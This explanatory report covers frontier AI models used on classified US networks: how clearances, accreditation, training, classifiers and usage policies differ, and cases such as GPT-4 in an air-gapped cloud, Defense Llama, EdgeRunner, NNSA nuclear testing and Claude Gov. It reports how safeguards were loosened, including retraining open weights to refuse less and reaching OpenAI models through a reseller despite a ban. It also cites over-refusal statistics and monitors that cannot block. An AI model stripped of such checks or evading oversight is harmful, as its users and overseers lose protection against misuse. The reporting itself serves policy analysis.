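# Frontier AI models for cleared government users on classified networks

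## Clearances, classified networks and the safeguards on a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Most people use them through a public app or website, but US intelligence and defence agencies have also used them since 2024. Developers now supply models that run on classified networks, which are government computer networks approved for Secret or Top Secret information and separated from the public internet. Some of these models refuse fewer requests than their public counterparts, and some come with looser contract terms.

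A security clearance is a decision about a person. It is separate from the approval of a computer system, the technical limits on a model and the contract between a company and an agency. Different offices control these four things, and any one of them can change without the others changing. It may be roughly true in some cases that people with clearances get the less restricted AI, but that summary treats all four as a single decision.

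### What a clearance certifies

A security clearance is a government decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer for Congress, defines the levels by the harm a leak would do: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Two further categories, usually added to Top Secret, have stricter access rules: Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs, which cover especially sensitive projects. Plenty of Top Secret material is therefore off limits to someone with only a Top Secret clearance.

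A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them for a job that needs one, and with rare exceptions they must be a US citizen. Investigators examine the applicant's background, and federal employees weigh the findings against thirteen guidelines, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, investigations in the spring of 2026 averaged 82 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 57 days for the tier that includes Secret. Automated record checks continue for as long as the person stays in the system, and have largely replaced reinvestigations every few years. An agency can revoke a clearance, and the holder can appeal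 within the agency, but courts generally don't intervene.

The clearance guidelines cover loyalty, reliability and vulnerability to pressure. One concerns past conduct on computer systems, but none covers whether a person knows any virology, can judge attack code or understands what an AI model gets wrong. So a clearance is decent evidence that someone will keep a secret, but weaker evidence of how they would use a model that answers more questions.

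A clearance does not by itself entitle its holder to see any particular document. Under President Clinton's 1995 executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, an employee needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a demonstrated "need-to-know", which in practice means a job-related reason to see the material. To use a model on a classified network, the employee also needs an account on that network, and the agency decides who gets one. The President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, however, see classified information without holding clearances, and agency heads can grant emergency or temporary access to people who have not finished the clearance process.

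The latest official government-wide count of cleared people is about 5.4 million, as of 1 October 2022, according to a footnote in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That count includes people eligible only for a "sensitive position", who may never see classified information. A senior defence official told the Senate in March 2023 that about 4.2 million Americans had clearances. GAO's figure is probably higher because it uses a wider definition, though the official may also have been repeating an old number.

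The most detailed count is an old one, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, 1,251,958 of them at Top Secret. The other three in ten had passed the vetting but did not have access.

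More recent figures suggest that the unused share has grown. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) charts both groups for the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025 ("the Pentagon" means the same body). ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, put that series at roughly 5.5 million eligible and 2.2 to 2.4 million in access in early fiscal 2026. The series leaves out four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and keeps some people who have already left their jobs, so it doesn't measure the whole cleared workforce, although the site treats it as if it does. All of these totals are rough. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete.

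A rule that gave anyone with a clearance a model with looser safeguards would cover several million people, perhaps half of whom have no current reason to access classified material.

### Approving the machine

Accreditation is the official approval that lets a system, including a hosted AI model, handle government data of a given sensitivity. Cloud services are accredited at different levels, with higher levels for more sensitive data. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers unclassified federal data, and its highest level is FedRAMP High. The military uses its own Impact Levels (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and IL6, the highest level, covers Secret data. Top Secret systems need a separate approval from the part of government responsible for them.

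Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers unclassified data, but a company can accurately announce an IL5 approval and still leave readers thinking that its model handles classified information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, states that the government authorised Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 workloads in June 2025. These are the highest certifications for unclassified data. A person can use an IL5 system without holding any clearance, so an IL5 approval is no evidence that a model handles classified information or that its users have passed a clearance investigation.

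The government also vets companies, and it approves them to do classified work by granting a facility clearance. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after an 18-month process. Each employee whose work requires classified information still needs a personal clearance.

Accreditation mostly covers infrastructure, such as encryption, administrators' access and separation from other systems. Checking whether the model answers well, or refuses the right things, takes different tests. The court found that cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use on Pentagon systems. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

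A classified network can also limit what the developer can do after it delivers a model. Many classified systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, adjust its filters overnight and cut off a customer, but it may lose all of these abilities when the model runs behind an air gap. Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts to Claude, and once it has handed a model over, it cannot alter the model or shut it down. Other suppliers may have kept more ability to see how their models are used, or a way to intervene, so who monitors use has to be established separately for each arrangement.

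### Where a limit can sit

A developer can try to prevent a particular use of a model through the model's training, separate software around it, or the contract.

Training teaches a model to refuse some user requests. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so it remains when the model runs on an air-gapped network. An operator's standing instructions can change some refusals, but reliably removing one usually takes more training. To change a deployed Claude model, for example, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, rather than update it like ordinary software.

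A safety classifier is a separate program that scores or blocks a model's inputs and outputs while the model is in use. Whoever runs the system can retune the classifier or switch it off without changing the model. They can also have it score without blocking. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users, has a monitor of this kind. It records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic does not see the scores.

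The usage policy lists what a customer agrees by contract not to do with a model, but it does not by itself prevent those uses. On the public service, the company can enforce the policy because it monitors use. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a user whom the company suspects of a violation may get a warning, slower service or a closed account. The company cannot monitor use this way on Pentagon systems, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy there as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

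These limits are easy to confuse because they look the same to a user whose request is blocked. Anthropic tells its public users that running into a real-time block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. A model may also do something that the contract forbids. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model, not a government version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court did not explain how they did this, so the fix could have been a different model, an adjusted filter or both. An outsider would want to know which, because these are quite different concessions to a government customer.

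### One request, three ways to block it

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance and a need to know is working on a Top Secret network. The analyst pastes in a four-page assessment marked "Top Secret" and asks for a half-page summary. This is ordinary office work and harms nobody.

A model trained for the general public might refuse to handle a document with classification markings even when the user is cleared. On the open internet such a document is probably a leak, a forgery or a film prop, so a developer could reasonably train its public model to avoid it. The model can't verify a user's clearance, because it receives the same text whether the user is in a secure room or an internet café. To loosen this limit, the developer trains a version that treats classification markings as routine. The new behaviour then applies to everyone who can reach that version, cleared or not. It may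 also spread further than intended, since training a model to accept markings might make it less cautious about neighbouring subjects, and only testing would show whether it has.

A safety classifier could catch the same request at a different point. It might react to the stamp or to a codeword in the header, and either stop the document before the model reads it or withhold the summary afterwards. Loosening the classifier means raising the score at which it acts, dropping the category, or having it only log. This doesn't change the model's own behavior, so an analyst could get past a relaxed classifier and still meet a refusal, which is one reason "we turned the filters off" is an incomplete description.

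The contract also restricts use. Anthropic's public policy bars users from gaining access "without permission" to "confidential or proprietary data". On a sensible reading, this covers someone with a stolen file but not the analyst, who has permission. Another company's terms might ban classified material outright, in which case the model would still produce the summary but the agency would be in breach. Loosening a usage policy requires new wording and the parties' agreement, but no change to the software. Anthropic states publicly that it may tailor restrictions by contract to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

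None of these limits involves checking the analyst's clearance, which the agency did when it issued the account. The analyst also may not paste the document into the public chatbot, even if the chatbot would respond. That rule is unrelated to AI safety and applies because the public service is not accredited to hold Top Secret data.

### What the gate might be, and the evidence for it

In every known arrangement, access to the looser model could depend on the user's clearance, the network, the agency or the contract. These usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one matters except where they differ. If uncleared staff at a civilian agency receive the same loosened version, clearance is not the condition. If two agencies with equally cleared staff and equally secure networks get different terms, the difference comes from the contract. If a cleared officer using the public app at home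 gets the same refusals as the public, the permission is tied to the system at the office.

Outsiders can't settle this by experiment, because they can't send prompts to a model on a Secret network as they can to a public one. They have to rely on documents and statements, which vary in quality.

Court records are the best available evidence. The ruling in Anthropic's case, dated 27 August 2026, draws on emails and sworn declarations that the other side had good reason to challenge. But "undisputed" in such a ruling means that nobody contested the point with evidence, not that a judge inspected the servers. Much of what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote about how Claude runs on Pentagon systems comes from Anthropic's own declarations. Court records also cover only what is relevant to the dispute.

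Released contracts give the exact wording, which matters when a dispute depends on a clause or two. They tend to reach the public in pieces, because a company publishes only the extracts it chooses or the government blacks out parts of the text. (Even the clearance statistics for 2019 were released with the intelligence agencies' denial rates blacked out.) The important terms may also be in another contract further down the chain. Anthropic reached the Pentagon largely through partner companies' platforms, and those partners were the ones who agreed to its usage policy. Even a complete contract records only what the parties promised and can't show what people typed into the model.

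Company statements come from the people who know the model best, but who also have a commercial interest in it. The company chooses what to mention and can change a web page at any time. The statements also tend to be vague on important points. For example, the phrase about Anthropic's judgement comes with no test that an outsider could apply.

Officials' remarks need the most care, because officials often speak during a negotiation or a dispute. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, while still exchanging contract drafts with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he wrote in an email, "I think we are very close here."

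## Models on government-controlled systems: GPT-4, Llama and the nuclear laboratories

Almost two years before Michael wrote that email, Microsoft began running a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. OpenAI had built the model, but Microsoft ran it and the government decided who could use it. Later deployments divided the work in much the same way, with an agency or its contractor, rather than the developer, controlling the running model. When anyone loosened a safeguard, it was usually someone other than the developer.

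### GPT-4 behind an air gap

The service went live on 2 May 2024, five days before Microsoft announced it. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the project had taken 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told her that the model was on a special network that only the US government could access. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. That is under 1% of the 1.25 million people who had access to Top Secret information in 2019, so a clearance alone would not have been enough for most of them.

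Chappell called the model static, meaning that it could read a file but would not learn from it. His reason was secrecy, since a model that learned from one analyst's questions might reveal them to another. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024) attributed the restriction to the air gap, although models can be trained on air-gapped networks. The public GPT-4 doesn't change as people talk to it either, because OpenAI alters its models in separate training runs. Microsoft promised that the agencies' prompts would not be used in any such run.

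Chappell also said, in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), that government users could "fine tune it" and "add their own data". This seems to contradict his other statement, though both could be true if a customer trains a separate copy and leaves the original unchanged. He doesn't clarify this in his quoted remarks.

When the service was announced, the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it. Chappell wouldn't predict a date for approval, because the government controls that process. Approval for Top Secret work came on 16 January 2025, eight and a half months after the service was switched on. Microsoft (2025) announced that day that 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud, including the service that carries OpenAI's models, could operate under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving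 computer systems. DefenseScoop reported that the service by then offered the newer GPT-4o.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service was authorized for Top Secret data before Secret data. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) reports that Microsoft obtained FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 authorization in September 2024, then Top Secret, and then IL6, the level for Secret data, in early February 2025.

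The delay between public and classified versions has since shrunk. GPT-4 reached the isolated cloud about fourteen months after its public release. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) put that model in the Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026, about five weeks after the public got it. (This service is separate from the classified agreement, with its disputed refusal clause, that OpenAI reached directly with the Pentagon a few weeks later.)

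It is not clear that Microsoft loosened any restrictions. Chappell presented the 2024 service as the capability that unclassified users already had, moved to a secure place, and the company announced GPT-5.2 without mentioning any change to what the model refuses. The documentation for Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for unclassified government work, has more detail about filters. In 2025 Microsoft told Azure Government customers that some of its abuse monitoring was off and that they were responsible for detecting misuse. Content filters stayed on by default, and customers could apply for different ones.

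Under Microsoft's general rules, any customer can adjust how severe a text must be before a filter acts. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and Microsoft considers only those who are managed by its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. Eligibility does not depend on individual users' clearances. The air-gapped clouds may have different rules.

Microsoft also set the contract terms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, according to a WIRED investigation relayed in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. WIRED relied on unnamed sources for the experiments, but a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service was open to the US government that year under Microsoft's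 own terms. OpenAI's ban therefore seems to have had little practical effect on a customer who came through a reseller. When OpenAI dropped the ban, one critic told The Intercept (2024) that the new policy might avoid the subject of military contracting by focusing on weapons.

### Llama and Defense Llama

Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, also prohibited military use until 4 November 2024, when the company opened Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security and to many partners. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and that Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data.

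The announcement changed who had permission to use Llama but had little effect on access, because anyone could already download the weights. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) noted that reports had just surfaced suggesting that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with possible military uses. Meta's ban was in force at the time of the reported work.

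Scale AI, a defence contractor that Meta had invested in, unveiled Defense Llama on the same day. Scale had developed it from Llama 3 over the previous year, so the work must have begun under the old terms. Meta presumably consented, since Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the model as a collaboration between the two companies. Scale trained it further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and trained it to write in the house style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Users could access it only through Scale's Donovan platform, inside controlled government environments. Some were already using it on classified networks, but Scale wouldn't name the networks or the units.

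Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, openly wanted fewer refusals. He told DefenseScoop that it made sense for a public model to avoid talking about warfare, but he objected that such models kept refusing after Scale had installed them on secure networks for trained and approved officials. He said an officer planning an exercise would slam the laptop shut if the model replied, "You should seek a diplomatic solution."

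Tadross then put two questions to Defense Llama and to a commercial model that the article doesn't name. One was about choosing a munition to destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility, and the other was about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both at length, and the commercial model declined both. The demonstration is decent evidence that Scale had changed the model's behaviour on questions of this kind, but it doesn't show much about how often either model refuses, because Scale picked the questions and the competitor.

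It also doesn't show whether the answers were right. Later that month The Intercept (2024) showed munitions and targeting specialists an advertisement from Scale's website, in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with minimal collateral damage. Defense Llama recommends three, weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. All the specialists thought the answer was too flawed to be useful. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, found that it mislabelled a warhead and included a type of 500-pound bomb that isn't in the US arsenal. He also objected to the question, because it named one family of bombs and so excluded the weapons that planners generally use to limit damage. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that anyone who proposed using such a model for this in a real targeting cell would be "laughed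 out of the room".

Scale replied that the picture was a hypothetical website example and was never meant to show what the deployed model could do. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". The objection is fair, since none of these specialists had used the product. But Scale had chosen the example itself and had given DefenseScoop a live demonstration with much the same scenario.

N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, was most worried about an analyst with no munitions training, who would be less likely to question the incorrect details. A clearance investigation doesn't test for such training. A refusal would have annoyed that analyst without misinforming them.

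### What changes when the user holds the weights

Scale could do all this because it had the model's parameters. A customer or contractor can retrain an open-weight model to refuse fewer requests, whereas a customer using a closed model has to persuade the developer to produce another version, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Gov. As with Claude on Pentagon systems, the developer cannot read the prompts or switch the model off, and its usage policy applies only as a licence condition. Meta could sue over a breach, but it would first have to discover it, which is hard to do on a classified network.

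OpenAI entered this position voluntarily in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds AI systems for the military, trained the smaller one on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The resulting model can run on a laptop without a network, which suits a unit whose connection has been cut or whose data is too sensitive to send anywhere.

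*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares EdgeRunner's model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four sets of military questions at three settings for how long each model reasons. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven were ties. Some of those ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On the 142 questions about cyber operations, at the middle setting, EdgeRunner's model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because the test was too small to rule out chance. The company also wrote and vetted the tests, which it keeps private, although it lets US service members and civil servants ask to audit them.

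Even so, a contractor can evidently make a small open model useful for a narrow range of military work without asking the developer for anything. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances, because the vendor can't take the model away. He concludes that open-weight models are the most governable kind of AI from the state's point of view.

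He is right about withdrawal, but "governable" is too generous. The same weights are available to the state's adversaries on the same terms. A government that no longer depends on the vendor's restrictions also loses the vendor as a check, so the agency or its contractor has to do any monitoring. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons systems and assessing risks to civilians. The military also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. The Brennan Center is a critic of the Pentagon's AI programme, but if its account is right, the government has taken over monitoring from the developer while reducing its own oversight in general.

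### How often models refuse military questions

EdgeRunner also supplied the most striking figures on refusals, which help it sell its own product. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. They put the resulting 221 questions to 31 public models. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model classified the reply as a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, a deflection that avoided the question, or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank replies were counted separately.

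The table shows the results for ten of the models, in per cent. Some rows don't add up to 100 because the table omits the rare replies in which a model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9 | 52.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
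| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Microsoft put GPT-5.2 in its Secret and Top Secret clouds. If the copy there behaves like the public one, analysts who ask about violence or terrorism must be getting many refusals. But it may behave differently. FitzGerald and colleagues tested public versions through ordinary commercial services, so their figures don't measure how a classified copy behaves.

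FitzGerald and colleagues think the blank replies probably came from filters running alongside the model, and they expect these filters to be fairly easy to remove for a military customer. About an eighth of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank. Most of what the veterans encountered, though, was the models' trained behaviour. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 83% with it on.

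EdgeRunner's own model, built from gpt-oss-20b and trained on military documents, still refused 96.7% of the questions, against 97.0% for gpt-oss-20b. Training a model on a subject evidently doesn't stop it from refusing questions about that subject. The company then altered the model specifically to refuse less. Its answer rate rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. A version that answered 93% of the questions lost about 14% on those tasks. Whoever holds the weights can therefore loosen the safeguard without the developer, but loosening it further makes the model worse at other military work. FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company builds military models, conclude that the lasting remedy is a military model that never receives such safety training.

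The veterans picked questions that they expected to cause trouble, so these rates don't estimate how often a model would refuse a soldier's ordinary question. The set is private, so outsiders can't judge how ordinary the questions are. The wording or selection of the questions also affects the rates a great deal. When the company had three AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 60% to 29%.

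By contrast, models rarely refused questions in a very different test. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned passages from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions. One question is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions. Most of the 21 models tested refused no questions, and the one that refused most, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused nine (1.7%). The best models answered about 95% of the questions correctly and the worst about 81%.

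Among the models that took both tests, DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the multiple-choice questions and 25.8% of the veterans' questions, while GPT-5 Mini refused none of the multiple-choice questions and 94.7% of the veterans'. The researchers had reviewed the multiple-choice questions to keep violence out, and those questions required only picking an option, whereas the veterans wanted an answer they could use. Even so, Johns and colleagues found that words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger a few refusals in multiple-choice questions about when troops may fire.

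*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, reports refusal rates for a slightly later generation of models, and these fall between the two. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5, refused 4.4% and 2.9%. Among these five, the two models that refused least also scored lowest on keeping to the law when they did answer, so the researchers' conclusion that legal compliance is "completely decoupled" from how often a model refuses goes a bit far.

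Tadross's complaint therefore has some support. Public models refuse legitimate military questions, and some refuse nearly all such questions on subjects that soldiers expect to be awkward. The models rarely refuse questions about the rules soldiers must follow, so a less restrictive model would help a cleared user little with those.

### The nuclear laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that they would install one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network and share the model with researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories. This meant putting a copy of the model's parameters, which OpenAI otherwise keeps private, on a government machine. A laboratory with such a copy might be technically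 able to retrain the model, as EdgeRunner did with gpt-oss, in which case only the agreement with OpenAI would prevent it from doing so.

OpenAI said that it would review the nuclear uses selectively and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. In arrangements like this, clearances are usually treated as a reason to trust the user. At Los Alamos they also let OpenAI's staff see work that an air gap would otherwise hide from them, although how much they see in practice is unclear.

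Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, instead tested whether its models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. NNSA's experts began trying to get such information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a Top Secret environment. A company can't easily run this test alone, because judging whether an answer would help someone build a bomb requires classified knowledge of how to build one.

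Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Microsoft had made a similar claim for GPT-4 in May 2024, and Scale AI had announced the first large language model on a classified network in 2023. The claims don't quite contradict each other, because each company defined its milestone differently, and NNSA's tests began a few weeks before Microsoft's service went live.

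The tests led to a safety classifier for the public version of Claude, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. It sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones, to distinguish a student asking about reactors from someone seeking a weapon design. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the classifier is based on a list of nuclear risk indicators that NNSA drew up. The partners tested it on more than 300 synthetic prompts so that nobody had to read real users' conversations. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped refine it without sharing the secrets behind each correction.

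In what Anthropic calls preliminary testing, the classifier was right on 96% of 300 prompts, which means it made about a dozen mistakes. The figure combines missed dangers and false alarms, which have very different consequences, and the test was too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if half the prompts were harmless and the classifier passed all of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, it might wrongly flag many physics students, given how many nuclear questions people ask Claude. Synthetic prompts may also be clearer than real ones. Anthropic has since run the classifier on live traffic and reports that early data suggest it works well there, but gives no comparable figure.

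In this case, cleared people used a classified system to add a restriction to the public model. They needed their clearances to judge the answers, but the resulting classifier applies to users without clearances. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The Energy Department also has other plans for Claude. Under a wider partnership, Anthropic has proposed giving the model access to fifty years of the department's research.

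## Anthropic's Claude Gov

In June 2024, while NNSA's experts were still testing whether they could get nuclear secrets from Claude, Anthropic loosened its terms for other parts of the government. It later built Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security agencies. More is public about Claude Gov than about any other model on the classified networks, because Anthropic sued the Department of War in March 2026 and its executives described the models in sworn statements.

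### From contract exceptions to a separate model

In 2024, Anthropic added exceptions to its usage policy that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, provided they had legal authority to do it. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied to everyone.

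The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale, which requires stricter precautions for more dangerous models. An agency would have needed new terms to use a new model above that level for intelligence work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't mention this limit when describing the policy as of January 2026, so Anthropic may have dropped it by then.

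The models were still the commercial ones. Amazon Web Services offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in its marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work. The models could therefore still refuse to help an analyst who had permission to study a sabotage campaign, because Anthropic had trained their refusals with the general public in mind.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company that works for the military. The Department of War began using Claude Gov in March 2025, also through partners' platforms. When Anthropic announced the models publicly in June 2025, it said that agencies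 at the highest level of national security were already using them and that only people who worked in such classified environments had access.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people and contractors for the Pentagon, also granted Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months, while the usage restrictions were in force. The court took this as a sign that the restrictions had not worried the Department. That inference may be too strong, since this kind of vetting mostly concerns a company's ownership, its staff and how it protects secrets. Better evidence came in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the Department. The Department may have spent much less than that.

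In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to run models on classified government networks, to run them at the national laboratories and to build special versions for national security agencies. Microsoft and Scale AI made rival claims, but Microsoft was running OpenAI's model and Scale had adapted Meta's. Amodei's claims therefore hold up only if "frontier AI company" means one that deploys its own models.

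### Public Claude and Claude Gov compared

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov has some version of each, but only its training can stop a user from doing something. The table also compares who controls changes to the model.

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow its principles and to refuse harmful requests | Anthropic trains this model too, but it refuses less when it handles classified material |
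| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | The general policy bars, among other things, weapons design and malicious cyber operations | The policy for Pentagon work allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It bars mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
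| Enforcing the policy | Anthropic can warn a user, slow the service or close the account | Anthropic has only its contractual rights |
| Changing the model | Anthropic decides when to replace it | The Department tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it |

Anthropic's public claim about training is narrow. It said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which would cover an analyst working with a four-page assessment stamped as classified. It did not say that they would plan a strike or write attack code. It also said the models were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, working in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data.

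Anthropic has not published refusal rates for Claude Gov either. EdgeRunner's veterans found that the public Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused a third of their military questions. Anthropic said that the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but a developer can run the same tests on two models and accept different results.

Some trained restrictions probably remain. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority describes how Anthropic restricts Claude in general. The company has disabled the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles the model is supposed to follow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said these principles include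 balancing helpfulness with avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom.

The effects of principles like these are harder to predict than those of a list of forbidden subjects. A model trained to respect privacy might refuse an intelligence task the contract allows, or help with one the contract forbids. The appeals court's majority stressed the risk of unwanted refusals, writing that trained restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". The best-documented occasion, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model. It is unclear how much of the constitution applies to Claude Gov, since Anthropic wrote the version it published in January 2026 for its general-access models.

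Whoever runs Claude Gov could use the monitor's risk scores, for instance to identify users whose prompts need review. The court did not say who reads the scores, if anyone does, or why the monitor cannot block prompts. One plausible reason is that a commander would not want a filter to interrupt an operation by wrongly blocking a prompt.

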